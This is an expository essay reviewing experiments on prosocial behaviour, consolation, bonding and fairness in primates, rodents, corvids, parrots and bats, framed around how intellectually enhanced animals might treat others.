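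It is unclear how well a score describes a whole species. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) notes that 11 of the 15 species were represented by a single group, and groups of one species can differ greatly. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, found that marmoset families with more female helpers were less generous. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, gave three groups in a Zambian sanctuary a button that released fruit juice from a fountain too far away for the pusher to drink from at the same time. The 29 chimpanzees that regularly used the button pushed it more over the weeks, and less when the juice flowed where nobody could drink it. The more tolerant groups were more generous, and pushers in the least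 tolerant group favoured their own families more. An enhanced chimpanzee's starting values would therefore depend partly on which chimpanzees it had grown up with.

Tolerant animals do not always give to others, though. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task*, tested 13 bonobos, a species with a reputation for tolerance. The adults showed no prosociality in either a benefit-choice test or a group service test.

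Marmosets, relatives of the lion tamarins, are among the most generous primates in such experiments. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes adults that hold out food, call the young and wait for them to come and take it. But their sharing depends on circumstances. In *Ecological factors affecting prosociality in marmoset monkeys*, Mysorekar, Vispute and Miller (2026) offered pieces of sweet gel to six families, 29 animals in all, after zero, one or three hours without food. The marmosets shared more when the piece was large and less when they had gone longer without food. The researchers counted it as sharing when one marmoset ate undisturbed with another close by, which is closer to tolerance than to giving. A large piece is also easier for several monkeys to eat from. In the three families with the most complete data, only the effect of time without food remained. Marmosets treat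 even their own families less well when hungry, so how kindly an enhanced marmoset behaved might depend a good deal on how well fed it was.

### The trapped rat

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues shut a rat in a transparent restrainer and let its cagemate roam outside. The free rats learned to open the door and soon did so quickly. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* describes a second experiment in which another restrainer held chocolate. The free rats typically opened both and shared the chocolate with the cagemate they had released.

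The free rat may have felt sorry for its cagemate, but opening the door also gave it company, which rats find rewarding. *Animal empathy reconsidered* asks whether a "basic selfish desire for social contact" might be enough to explain the rescue. The rat might also have been attracted to the door itself. A study of mice concluded, in the words of its title, that *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool*.

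Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, taught rats to open the restrainer door before any companion was inside. The rats then opened it more often and sooner when it held a cagemate than when it was empty. Curiosity about the door is therefore a poor explanation for the rats' behaviour, but a desire for company would also explain it.

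Varying which rat is trapped doesn't settle the question either. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) found that rats freed strangers of their own strain as readily as cagemates, but didn't free strangers of an unfamiliar strain until they had lived with one rat of that strain. Rats might feel more sympathy for familiar kinds of rat, or they might just prefer their company. Either way, the finding bears on Darwin's hope that sympathy would spread from the tribe to all humanity, because living with one rat, without any argument, was enough for these rats to start helping strangers of its strain.

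A desire for company can't explain helping that does not bring the animals together. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) reviews experiments in which a rat chooses between two levers. Both deliver food, but one also gives an electric shock to a rat in the next compartment. Rats of both sexes shifted away from the harmful lever, though doing so did not let them join the other rat. They were less reluctant to choose the harmful lever when it gave three pellets and the harmless one gave only one. In a later version, where the only way to avoid shocking the neighbour was to go without food, females gave more shocks than males. In older experiments described in *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis*, rats stopped pressing a lever for food when it also shocked their neighbour, and rhesus monkeys refused to pull a chain that fed them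 but shocked a companion.

### What moves the helper

Each control in these experiments, such as the empty enclosure or the mesh over the bowl, rules out one possible motive. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* describes a case that could be mistaken for helping without such a control. Capuchin monkeys passed tokens to a neighbour, but they kept passing tokens after the experimenters took the neighbour away.

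Controls of this kind can establish that an animal acts because of another animal, but they are much less useful for showing why the other animal matters. The chimpanzees in Zambia pushed more when others could drink, but after about a third of their 3,636 pushes they joined the drinkers or headed towards them. Van Leeuwen and colleagues accept that some of the chimpanzees may have been acting mainly for themselves, and say that their design cannot separate the motives. The same difficulty affects a benefit-choice test in which rats preferred to feed a real partner but not a toy one, because a rat that chose the generous option also got to eat beside another rat.

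The shock experiments rule out a desire for company as the motive, but not a desire to relieve the animal's own discomfort. Charron and colleagues review evidence that fear spreads between rats. A rat that watches another receive shocks will freeze, and it can learn to fear a tone by being with a rat that already fears it. A rat that avoids the harmful lever may therefore be protecting itself from distress at the other rat's pain. To find out, experimenters would have to give it an equally easy way to escape the sights and sounds of that pain, and see whether it still chose to prevent the shock. Even if it did, it might have learned that it is safer living near rats that are quiet.

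Psychologists face some of the same problems with people, but they can at least ask people about their motives. An enhanced chimpanzee or rat could also answer, though like a person it might be wrong about itself or have reasons to flatter its audience. How it used its new abilities would be better evidence. A clever enough rat could rewire the levers to spare its neighbour, which would suggest concern for the neighbour, or soundproof the wall, which would suggest it only wanted to stop hearing the neighbour's distress.

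## Do crows, ravens and parrots help one another?

Chimpanzees, marmosets and rats are all mammals, so they may help one another because of something they inherited from a common ancestor. Burkart's link between generosity and infant care has a similar weakness. Apart from humans, all the cooperative breeders (species in which individuals other than the parents help raise the young) in that comparison belonged to a single family of South American monkeys.

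Birds provide a more independent test because their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 300 million years ago, according to the Max Planck Society. Yet parrots and corvids, the crow family, solve many problems about as well as great apes do. The outer part of a bird's forebrain is arranged differently from the mammalian cortex and lacks its layers, but Rössler and Auersperg (2022), in *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, report that parrots and corvids have numbers of neurons there comparable to those of primates. If these birds also help one another, a disposition to help has probably evolved more than once.

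### Magpies on a seesaw

Azure-winged magpies live in East Asia and nest in colonies. They breed cooperatively, and both relatives and non-relatives help at the nest. In *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016) gave nine birds in two groups the seesaw test that most of the ravens failed, using mealworms and crickets as food. In the last two of five sessions, food reached a group-mate in 98% of trials in one group and 96% in the other.

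The magpies landed less and less often when the board was empty or a net covered the food, but they kept landing when others could eat. The net trials came last, and the birds might have grown bored by then, so the experimenters repeated the test and the empty control afterwards. The two groups then landed in 92% and 98% of the trials with food, and in 12% and 20% of those without.

The magpies also acted without prompting. When the provider landed, another bird was already waiting by the food in only four of the 97 successful trials. In an earlier choice test, jackdaws fed a partner only after the partner showed interest in the right box, which may just have drawn their attention to that box.

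Five of the nine magpies provided almost all the help. They were so quick that nobody can tell whether the other four were unwilling to help or just too slow. Partly because of those four, the difference between the test and the controls across all nine birds was not quite statistically significant in the original sessions, but it was when the experimenters repeated the test.

### Eight species compared

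In a 2020 study, Horn and colleagues compared these magpies with seven other corvid species, 72 birds in all. They counted only food delivered by birds that landed significantly more often in the test than in either control. Only 12 birds met this strict rule, which cut the second magpie group's score from 96% to 64%.

| Species | Breeds cooperatively | Nesting | Food delivered, by group | Birds that passed both controls |
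|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Colonial | 98%, 64% | 4 of 8 |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | Territorial | 70%, 0% | 1 of 5 |
| Carrion crow | Yes | Territorial | 57% | 2 of 6 |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | Colonial | 33% | 2 of 10 |
| Common raven | No | Territorial | 21% | 1 of 7 |
| Large-billed crow | No | Territorial | 16% | 1 of 9 |
| Rook | No | Colonial | 2% | 1 of 3 |
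| Siberian jay | No | Territorial | 0%, 0% | 0 of 7 |

To find out what predicted helping, the researchers analysed how often 51 of the birds landed on the perch when doing so could feed others. Overall, birds from cooperatively breeding species landed more often. Males landed more often if their species nested in colonies than if it defended territories, and this result held whichever species the researchers left out. Females instead landed more often if their species bred cooperatively, but this evidence is much weaker because only two of the species breed cooperatively and the result held in only two of the eight reanalyses that each left out one species.

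Some of the low scores may have little to do with generosity. Only three of the 12 rooks got used to the apparatus, so few birds could give or receive food. The Siberian jays were the only birds tested in the wild, where they had other things to attend to. The New Caledonian crow group that delivered nothing had only two birds. In the other group, a juvenile supplied 95% of the food, all of it to adults, although nobody has recorded young New Caledonian crows feeding others in the wild.

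Horn and colleagues suspect that tolerance at the nest explains both patterns. Cooperative breeders must tolerate helpers and young that are not their own, and colonial breeders must tolerate close neighbours. They also suggest that colonial males give food to advertise their strength and rank, since fighting over rank may be especially harmful with so many rivals nearby. Even if giving food serves this function, the male might feel only an urge to feed others. But if he wants to impress, greater intelligence could lead him to give mainly where others are watching.

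Intelligence doesn't explain the ranking. Horn and colleagues see no reason to think that the less generous territorial species are less intelligent than the others. Burkart also found no sign that primates with larger brains gave more.

### Passing one test and failing another

Carrion crows and azure-winged magpies were among the most generous species on the seesaw, but neither helped its group-mates in a test with tokens. Horn, Zewald and colleagues (2021), in *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies*, trained seven crows and four magpies to exchange bottle tops or plastic rings for food at a small table. They then gave one bird ten tokens and moved the table in front of the next compartment, which held its group-mates. The bird could no longer trade, but it could push tokens through the wire mesh for the others to use. The birds pushed only three tokens through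 in total, each time when no bird was there to receive it.

The crows and magpies may not have cared whether the birds next door ate, but some of their behaviour suggests that they did not understand what the tokens were for. When they had no tokens at hand, they sometimes pushed other objects through the mesh, as if handing something over produced the food. The crows hid only 6% of the tokens they couldn't trade for food and the magpies 2.3%, whereas ravens in a similar test had hidden about half of theirs. The birds next door did not beg more when they could have traded, and the crows in particular stood by the table rather than beside the bird that had the tokens.

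Lack of practice at passing tokens is a less convincing explanation. These birds had never passed anything through that partition in training, but crows and ravens in an earlier experiment had plenty of practice trading with a person through the partition between them and their neighbours, and they still passed each other very few tokens.

The seesaw task is easier for a bird than a choice test. The bird has already learned to bring food within its own reach by landing on a perch, and now the food is in a different place. In a choice test, the bird's own food may also distract it, as it may distract chimpanzees. The magpies did even better in a natural setting. In an experiment that Horn and colleagues review, they gave away their own food, more often when neighbouring birds had none.

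Helping can also depend on whether the giver gets something. Pinyon jays, which breed cooperatively, preferred feeding a neighbour to delivering food to an empty cage, but only when they got something themselves.

Test difficulty is a weaker explanation for the ravens' results, because they have done badly in every kind of test. In Di Lascio, Nyffeler and colleagues (2012), *Ravens (Corvus corax) are indifferent to the gains of conspecific recipients*, five hand-reared ravens took no account of what a partner would get. In another choice test, ravens were no more likely to pull a tray that fed a neighbour than one in front of an empty compartment, and they mostly stopped pulling once they got nothing themselves. Massen and colleagues repeated their token test with the rest of the flock as possible recipients. When the others could trade the tokens, the only raven to pass any was the male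 that had passed ten to his partner in the first experiment, and he passed two. When the ravens could trade for themselves, none of them gave any tokens away.

But these were mostly young or unpaired birds. In *An 'unkindness' of ravens*, Lambert, Massen and colleagues (2017) limit their conclusion to unpaired ravens, which they say do not seem to act for another's benefit without immediate gain to themselves. A raven with a mate depends on that mate for years and might treat it differently. The evidence suggests that an enhanced raven would start with little generosity towards the flock in general, but does not show how the raven would treat its mate.

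### Parrots with tokens and tools

African grey parrots have succeeded where the crows and magpies failed. In *Parrots Voluntarily Help Each Other to Obtain Food Rewards*, Brucks and von Bayern (2020) tested greys and blue-headed macaws in pairs. One bird had ten metal rings but could not reach the experimenter, who traded walnuts for rings. Its neighbour could reach the experimenter but had no rings. Seven of the eight greys passed rings to their neighbour in their first trial, before they could know they would later swap roles. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Parrots Will Share Currency to Help Their Pals Purchase Food*, the greys passed about half their rings on average, while the six macaws kept almost 90% of theirs.

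The greys passed far fewer rings when the next compartment was empty or when the neighbour could not trade either, so they were not simply playing or trying to get the rings closer to the experimenter. The macaws moved rings towards the experimenter's hand whether or not another bird was there, as The Conversation's *African grey parrots help each other in times of need* explains, so they apparently were just trying to get the rings closer. Greys gave more to birds they were socially closer to, and also gave more after receiving more. Rössler and Auersperg note that the second effect appeared even when the rings were useless, so the parrots may have been copying what their partner had just done rather than repaying it.

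These parrots gave up very little by being generous. Christina Riehl, a biologist at Princeton University, told Smithsonian magazine that they might have been more reluctant if they could have spent the rings themselves. The ravens did have that choice, and they kept everything.

The greys did less well in a choice test. Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm*, let eight of them choose between a token that fed both birds and one that fed only the chooser. They favoured the generous token when the two birds took turns choosing, but not when one bird did all the choosing. Max Planck Society's *Prosocial and tolerant parrots help others to obtain food* (2020) presents the turn-taking result as proof of a general willingness to help. Rössler and Auersperg are more sceptical, because the greys also often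 chose the generous token when there was no partner to benefit. Kea, large parrots from New Zealand, did much the same. They may have liked the generous token because it made more food appear.

Goffin's cockatoos can use several kinds of tool, so experimenters can test whether they recognise which one a partner needs. In *Individual Goffin´s cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) show flexible targeted helping*, Laumer, Massen and colleagues (2021) gave one bird a stick, a ball and two useless objects. Its partner, behind a transparent wall with small windows, had a food box that needed either the stick or the ball. Cockatoos like pushing things through holes, and as a group they passed objects about as often whether or not there was a partner to help. However, three of the eight birds passed the correct tool more often when a partner was there to use it than when only the box was there. One of these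 three was also significantly more likely to pass the correct tool first.

These three cockatoos could have done this by working out what their partners needed, but begging at the right time may also have prompted some of the help. Their partners begged in more trials when they had a box to open than when they had none, whereas the partners of the other five begged in more trials when they had no box. It is less obvious how a bird could tell from begging which tool to pass, unless its partner reached for the right one.

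### Four parrots on the seesaw

The seesaw test gave the opposite result for greys and macaws. Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, tested one group each of four parrot species. In the last two sessions, food reached a group-mate in 98% of trials among eclectus parrots (which breed cooperatively), 94.3% among blue-headed macaws, 78.3% among galahs (Australian cockatoos) and 25% among African greys.

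The greys' low score may reflect competition over food rather than selfishness. A grey landed on the perch in every trial, and in the first two sessions the group delivered food 85% and 93% of the time, but deliveries then fell sharply. Brucks and colleagues suspect that some birds took over the apparatus and kept others away from the food. When they repeated the test some weeks later, the score was 82.5%. Greys are not very tolerant around food in a group. The token test avoided that problem by putting two birds in separate compartments, so the two tests may have measured different aspects of greys' social behaviour.

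High scores should be read as cautiously as low ones. The percentages for parrots include every bird's deliveries, unlike those for corvids in the table. Only one of the seven macaws landed significantly more often in the test than in both controls. None of the greys did, so they would have scored zero under the stricter rule used for corvids. In more than 90% of the macaws' deliveries, another bird was already waiting for the food. The evidence for eclectus parrots looks stronger, because three of the five met the stricter rule and they always landed before a recipient had arrived.

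To keep the birds interested, the experimenters put food in front of the perch in every sixth trial. Two eclectus parrots and two galahs learned that repeatedly stepping on the perch in control sessions brought the next of these trials sooner. Excluding these birds lowers the eclectus group's deliveries over all five sessions from about 99% of trials to 49%. Brucks and colleagues report that the main comparisons between species are much the same without them. But a bird that steps on the perch out of habit can feed its companions without meaning to.

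The parrot results support the link between cooperative breeding and helping, though only one of the four species breeds that way. They contradict the finding about colonies, because male parrots from territorial species landed more often than males from the one colonial species. The explanations have also changed with the results. In 2020 the researchers thought the macaws' small flocks might explain why they did not help. In 2025 Brucks and colleagues suggested that living in small groups makes macaws depend more on one another, which would explain why they did help. Both ideas are reasonable, but nobody has tested either on a new set of species.

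### Do the birds want others to benefit?

Confusion is more likely to hide a motive to help than to give the appearance of one, because a bird that does not understand the apparatus should act in much the same way whether or not its companions can benefit. The crows' failure with tokens is therefore little evidence of whether they care, while the magpies' and greys' success is better evidence that they noticed what their actions did for others. The ravens' failure on the seesaw is evidence of intermediate strength. They had all learned to work it for themselves, so they should have understood it, but in a group test a quicker bird can still take the perch before a willing one.

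An animal may notice what its action does for others without wanting them to benefit. Like the chimpanzees at the juice fountain, the magpies may only have wanted company. A magpie with that motive would pass both controls, because its group-mates have no reason to come close unless they can eat. Company is a poorer explanation for the greys, because the neighbour was also present when it could not trade. But a grey might enjoy watching the trading, or the neighbour's excitement over a walnut.

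Better evidence comes from birds that adjust what they give to what the other bird lacks. The magpies that shared more with companions that had no food did this, and the three cockatoos did it to some extent. Laumer and colleagues describe how courting Eurasian jays with two kinds of food to offer tended to share the kind their partner had not already eaten its fill of. A jay that only wanted to keep its partner close would have less reason to consider which food the partner still wanted. Jays therefore seem to respond to another bird's desires, at least when that bird is a prospective mate.

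Enhancement would probably improve this skill, since working out what others want depends partly on intelligence. Misunderstanding the tokens would also no longer explain a bird's failure to help. Even so, on present evidence, an azure-winged magpie would be a better starting point than a raven for an enhanced bird that is generous to its whole group.

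## Do animals form lasting bonds and comfort those in distress?

Ravens do badly in most tests of giving, but they may still respond when a companion gets hurt. A raven might become distressed itself, which psychologists call emotional contagion. It might also go over and preen the companion. Friendly contact that a bystander starts with a distressed individual is called consolation, though many researchers keep the word for contact that calms the victim. Sympathy is concern for the other's good. Charron and colleagues treat emotional contagion and sympathetic concern as the same thing, but an animal that catches another's distress may only want to get away from it. *The emergence of human prosociality* also distinguishes knowing how another feels from caring about it.

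Sympathy is the hardest of these to test. In *Does Sympathy Motivate Prosocial Behaviour in Great Apes?*, Liebal, Vaish and colleagues (2014) had apes watch a person steal a companion's food, then later gave them a chance to help that companion. If sympathy motivates apes to help, they should help more after a theft than when nobody has harmed the companion. An ape that had merely caught its companion's distress would have no particular reason to help.

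### Catching another's mood

Jessie Adriaense of the University of Vienna and her colleagues tested whether moods spread between ravens, as Science News reports in *Bad moods could be contagious among ravens* (2019). Eight ravens took part in pairs, according to ZME Science. They first learned that one box held cheese and another was empty, and then met a third, ambiguous box. A pessimistic raven should take longer to look inside. Next, one bird in each pair got either a treat or food it did not want. Its partner could see its behaviour but not the food, and then faced the ambiguous box again.

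Ravens that had watched a disappointed partner took much longer to investigate the box. Watching a contented partner had no comparable effect, perhaps because bad moods are easier to provoke or notice. According to *Testing the contagious nature of allopreening*, the watching birds showed hardly any signs of disappointment themselves, so they were not simply copying what they saw. But instead of catching their partner's mood, they may have inferred from its disappointment that they would get a poor meal too. Good moods may spread in livelier settings. *Early evidence for emotional play contagion in juvenile ravens* (Wenig, Boucherie and Bugnyar, 2021) reports signs of this among young birds at play.

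### Comfort after a fight

Researchers who study consolation usually wait for a fight, then follow the loser for about ten minutes and record every friendly contact. They watch the same animal again at the same time on a later day when it has not been fighting. If companions approach it sooner after the fight than on the later day, the fight probably prompted them to approach.

For *Do Ravens Show Consolation?*, Fraser and Bugnyar (2010) collected 152 such pairs of observations from a group of 13 hand-reared ravens. They counted sitting against the loser, preening it and touching it with the beak as friendly contact. On average, in 38% of the pairs, a bystander made friendly contact sooner in the observation after the fight than in the other observation, or only after the fight. The reverse happened in 15%. Comfort was more likely after chases and blows than after fights in which the loser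 merely gave way. In six of 64 cases, another raven, usually the winner of the fight, then attacked the comforter, though Fraser and Bugnyar could not tell how much the comforting had increased the risk of attack.

The comforters tended to be birds that often preened the loser and took its side in fights. Such birds touch each other a lot anyway, and once Fraser and Bugnyar allowed for this, only kin were still more likely to comfort the loser. The evidence that ravens comfort relatives is therefore stronger than the evidence for unrelated friends. The study also left out the birds' calls, so some losers may have asked for comfort, and it did not measure whether the contact calmed them.

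In *Bonobos Protect and Console Friends and Kin*, Palagi and Norscia (2013) tested whether contact with a bystander calms bonobos that have lost a fight. They analysed 555 pairs of observations from a zoo colony, counting how often losers scratched themselves, which apes do when they are anxious. Losers scratched more after a fight, but returned to their normal rate if a bystander had offered contact unasked. Losers that sought out the contact themselves went on scratching. Both kinds of contact made further attacks on the loser less likely, so safety alone does not explain why only one of them was calming. The losers that sought comfort may have been more upset to begin with.

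Palagi and Norscia also found that, in pairs of bonobos where comforting occurred, relatives offered contact at about 63% of their opportunities, close but unrelated companions at 25% and more distant ones at 12%. Bystanders offered comfort less often when the aggressor ranked high.

Apes differ in how much they console. In *Within-species variation eclipses between-species differences in Pan consolation*, Brooker, Webb and colleagues watched 40 bonobos and 50 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and saw bystanders console after 127 of 276 fights and other upsets. They found no difference between the species, despite the bonobo's gentler reputation. They made no control observations, and estimate that about 12% of the chimpanzee cases and 20% of the bonobo cases might have happened anyway. They note that observers of wild chimpanzees recorded consolation after about 22% of conflicts in one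 Tanzanian community but only 3.3% in a Ugandan one, where the hierarchy is steeper. Some chimpanzees also console more than others year after year, and *Long-term consistency in chimpanzee consolation behaviour reflects empathetic personalities* found that general friendliness does not account for this. The kindness of an enhanced chimpanzee would therefore probably depend partly on which individual was enhanced.

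### Comfort or self-protection?

An animal that has just lost a fight may attack a bystander, so a bystander that grooms it may be protecting itself. Schino and Marini (2012), in *Self-Protective Function of Post-Conflict Bystander Affiliation in Mandrills*, seem to have found this in mandrills, large African monkeys, at the Rome zoo. Across 576 pairs of observations, losers often attacked bystanders in the five minutes after a fight, and the bystanders that made friendly contact were mostly the ones that losers tended to attack. Once a bystander had made contact, the loser never attacked it during the observation period.

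Fraser and Bugnyar's ravens and Palagi and Norscia's bonobos look quite different on the points that separate care from self-protection:

| | Ravens | Bonobos | Mandrills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do losers turn on bystanders? | No clear increase | Almost never | Often |
| Who approaches the loser? | Mainly kin | Kin, then friends | Its likely targets |
| Is contact likelier after fiercer fights? | Yes | No | No |
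| Does contact calm the loser? | Not measured | Yes, if unasked | No |

Self-protection is a poor explanation for the ravens and for these bonobos, since a bystander has little need to appease a loser that is not going to attack it. The motive is less clear in other bonobos. *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, a study at a sanctuary, found that bystanders were more likely to comfort a victim that had already attacked another bystander. They may have feared being attacked next, or such victims may have been more upset. Chimpanzees also soothe the winners of fights. *Post-Conflict Affiliation by Chimpanzees with Aggressors* reports that adult males do this most, mainly to high-ranking males, and that the aggressors then tend to attack others less. An observer who sees only a chimpanzee's embrace therefore cannot tell whether the motive is kindness or social advantage.

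### Calming the victim or calming oneself

A bystander with nothing to fear from the loser may still find the fight upsetting. *Monkey see, monkey feel?* notes that the bystander may then groom the loser to reassure itself. Experimenters can make this explanation less likely by keeping the comforter from seeing what happened.

Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, tested for consolation in prairie voles, small North American rodents that live in lasting pairs. They separated two voles that lived together and gave one of them five mild foot shocks over 24 minutes, each with a tone. The other vole did not see this. When the two met again, the unshocked vole groomed its partner sooner and for longer than after a separation without shocks. After five minutes together, the shocked vole's anxiety on a maze test was back to normal, whereas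 shocked voles that had rested alone were still anxious. Voles comforted mates, siblings and unrelated cagemates in this way, but not strangers.

The comforter could still have been grooming to calm itself, because it caught its partner's stress. When a perforated barrier kept the two apart, the unshocked vole's level of a stress hormone closely followed the shocked vole's. When they could touch, the unshocked vole's level did not rise, which suggests that comforting calmed the comforter too. However, the shocked voles were also stressed and did not groom their partners more than usual, so stress alone does not make a vole groom. The comforter was responding to its partner's trouble, even if it partly wanted to feel better itself. An experimenter could calm the comforter in some other way and see whether it still groomed, though a drug that removed its distress might also remove its concern.

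Burkett and colleagues then blocked the comforters' receptors for oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. The treated voles groomed their partners as much as usual, but did not groom them more after the partners were shocked. Blocking the receptors only in one brain region that researchers have linked to empathy in humans had the same effect. Oxytocin may matter less for the bond itself, because voles bred without working receptors still form pairs, according to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*. Meadow voles, close relatives that mate promiscuously, did not groom their companions more after the companions were shocked.

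Consolation seems to depend less on intelligence than on a particular social disposition. Primatologists had suspected that it takes an advanced mind, since they saw it in apes but not in most monkeys. Yet prairie voles console each other, while closely related meadow voles do not. A meadow vole enhanced to human-level intelligence might therefore understand that its companion was frightened and still not comfort it.

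A strong bond does not guarantee comfort. Jackdaws pair for life, and *Wild jackdaws respond to their partner's distress, but not with consolation* (Hooper, Meekins and colleagues, 2021) tested whether males would comfort a frightened mate. The researchers expected that they would. They waited until the male had left a nest box where the female was sitting on eggs, then played the sound of a strange male landing on it. Every female fled, and most returned hesitantly a few minutes later. The researchers added six recordings of real attacks, in which a strange male had forced himself on the female, and analysed 24 pairs in all. Afterwards, the males touched and preened their mates less than before and tended to visit less often, though they brought food at the same rate. Hooper and colleagues suggest that the males were avoiding a possible danger in a confined space. The males may still have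 cared about their mates, but any concern they had did not outweigh their caution. Ravens in an aviary have less reason to be cautious, which may make them look kinder.

### How friendships form

Animals mostly comfort those they already have a bond with, and many of these bonds are between unrelated animals. Chimpanzees and bonobos groom, share food and form alliances with particular companions, and chimpanzees tend to give meat from a hunt to established friends, according to *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions*. Friends are useful to a chimpanzee mainly as allies against rivals. Brooker and colleagues cite evidence that the bonds a male forms while growing up predict how he later fares in the hierarchy. Chimpanzees that receive help seem to become more inclined to return it because they feel more warmly towards the helper, rather than because they keep track of favours.

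Researchers can watch a friendship between vampire bats from its first day. These bats live on blood, and when a female finds none on her nightly hunt, a roost-mate often regurgitates some of its own meal for her. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, note that the donors include unrelated females as well as kin. These food-sharing relationships develop from grooming and time spent together in the roost. To study how they form, experimenters put strangers together in small cages and later let them live in a larger group. They periodically removed one bat, withheld food from it for 24 hours, and recorded which bats groomed it and which fed it in the hour after its return.

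*Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats* also analyses the first meetings of 35 pairs of strangers. Observers scored six hours of hitting, biting, sniffing and licking, but these behaviours did not strongly predict which bats would later cooperate. A lasting bond therefore seems to depend a good deal on what happens after the first meeting. Bonds can also outlast captivity, as relationships that Ripperger and Carter measured over 21 months in a captive colony predicted which bats met while foraging in the wild. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* reports that a bat adopted the young of a non-relative in another colony, which researchers had assembled from sites at least 120 kilometres apart.

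A vampire bat's friends can feed it on nights when it finds no blood. But this benefit need not be the bat's motive for bonding, and an enhanced bat with plenty of food might still want friends, as well-fed people do.

### Love for particular individuals

Love and friendship are among the things humans most readily call worthwhile, and an enhanced bat or vole that kept its attachments would have something like them. These attachments are partial. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* describes pair-bonded prairie voles as seeking out their particular partner, becoming distressed when separated, and being aggressive towards strangers. A vole that only wanted company could make do with another vole. Humans do not usually think this kind of partiality makes love less worthwhile. A man who felt exactly the same about his wife as about everyone else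 would hardly seem to love her, and few people blame a mother for comforting her own child first. A vole that grooms its mate and ignores a frightened stranger is similar, except that many humans also think they owe the stranger something.

Voles showed concern for familiar cagemates even when they were unrelated. An enhanced vole might therefore come to treat a person it had lived with for years as a companion, but nearly everyone else would still be a stranger to it.

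## Do animals care about fairness?

An animal can love its mate and young without being fair to anyone. A fair animal would apply the same standard to everyone, including strangers, rivals and itself. People who care about fairness object when they get less than others for the same work. They may also object when they get more, or step in when one stranger cheats another.

In psychology, inequity aversion is a negative response to an unequal division. It is called disadvantageous when the animal gets less than its partner and advantageous when it gets more. Most experiments with animals have tested only the response to getting less. An envious animal would object to getting less as strongly as one that cared about fairness, so even a clear positive result would be weak evidence that an enhanced animal would treat others fairly.

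### The grape and the cucumber

Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal published the best-known experiment in 2003 as *Monkeys reject unequal pay*. They tested capuchins, monkeys that readily share food, in pairs separated by mesh. Brosnan gave each monkey in turn a token and held out her hand for its return. In the equality test, both monkeys earned a piece of cucumber for returning the token. In the inequality test, the partner earned a grape, which capuchins much prefer, while the other monkey still earned cucumber. In a third condition, the partner got the grape without doing anything.

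CBS News' *Even Monkeys Believe In Fair Play* reports that monkeys traded a token for cucumber in 95% of exchanges when their partner also got cucumber. The rate fell to 60% when the partner earned a grape for the same work, and to 20% when the partner got the grape for nothing. In about half of the failed exchanges the monkey didn't hand back the token, and in the rest it refused the cucumber. Sometimes it threw the token or the cucumber out of the test chamber. These results come from five females. Males had shown no such reaction in preliminary tests.

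Brosnan and de Waal also tested each monkey alone while grapes piled up in the compartment where its partner normally sat. The monkeys again refused more often than in the equality test, although no other monkey was getting anything. Critics suggested that capuchins simply lose interest in cucumber when they can see grapes, which had been out of sight in the equality test.

In a 2004 reply, Brosnan and de Waal accepted that the mere presence of better food affects the monkeys. But they pointed out that over the course of a test, refusals became more common when a partner was getting the grapes and less common when the grapes piled up next door with no partner there. This suggests that the partner made some difference, but it does not show that the monkeys minded the inequality, because watching another monkey eat grapes may simply make the grapes harder to ignore.

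Refusing did not make the division fairer, either. The partner kept its grape, and a monkey that threw away its cucumber had nothing. Brosnan and de Waal acknowledged that their monkeys could not change the division, and said they only wanted to find out whether the monkeys would recognise inequality at all.

### Disappointment with the human

A capuchin that refuses cucumber may be comparing itself with its partner, or it may have been hoping for a grape. It may also be reacting to the experimenter, who has grapes but gives it cucumber. Engelmann, Clift and colleagues call this last reaction social disappointment in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* (2017). On this account, the animal objects because the experimenter could have treated it better, and it would object just as much if no other animal were there.

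To separate these explanations, the experiment varied who distributed the food and whether a partner was present. Each of the nine chimpanzees had to pull a tool from a slot and push it into a hole to reach its food. Every trial began with good and poor food both in view. The good food then went to the neighbouring compartment, and the chimpanzee got the poor food. A human distributed the food for some of the chimpanzees, and a machine did it for the others, with no human in the room. Every chimpanzee had two sessions with a partner in the neighbouring compartment and two with that compartment empty.

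If chimpanzees compare themselves with a partner, they should refuse more often when a partner is present, whether or not a human distributes the food. If they merely hope for the good food, they should refuse about equally often in all four conditions. If they are disappointed in the experimenter, they should refuse more often when a human distributes the food, with or without a partner.

The chimpanzees refused in 26.1% of trials with the human and 2.4% with the machine. With the human, they refused more often when they were alone, which is the opposite of what inequity aversion predicts. Engelmann and colleagues suspect that seeing another chimpanzee eat makes it harder to turn food down. They thought it unlikely that the chimpanzees were refusing in order to get better food from the human, because the animals hardly ever begged or threw things and mostly dropped the tool and went to sit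 in a corner.

Each chimpanzee met only the human or only the machine, so the study compared groups of four or five animals, and differences in temperament could explain part of the difference between them. In *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with 12 monkeys that pulled a lever for food. In the human group, the typical monkey refused 25% of the food in a session when alone and 16.7% with a partner. In the machine group, the figures were 4.2% and zero.

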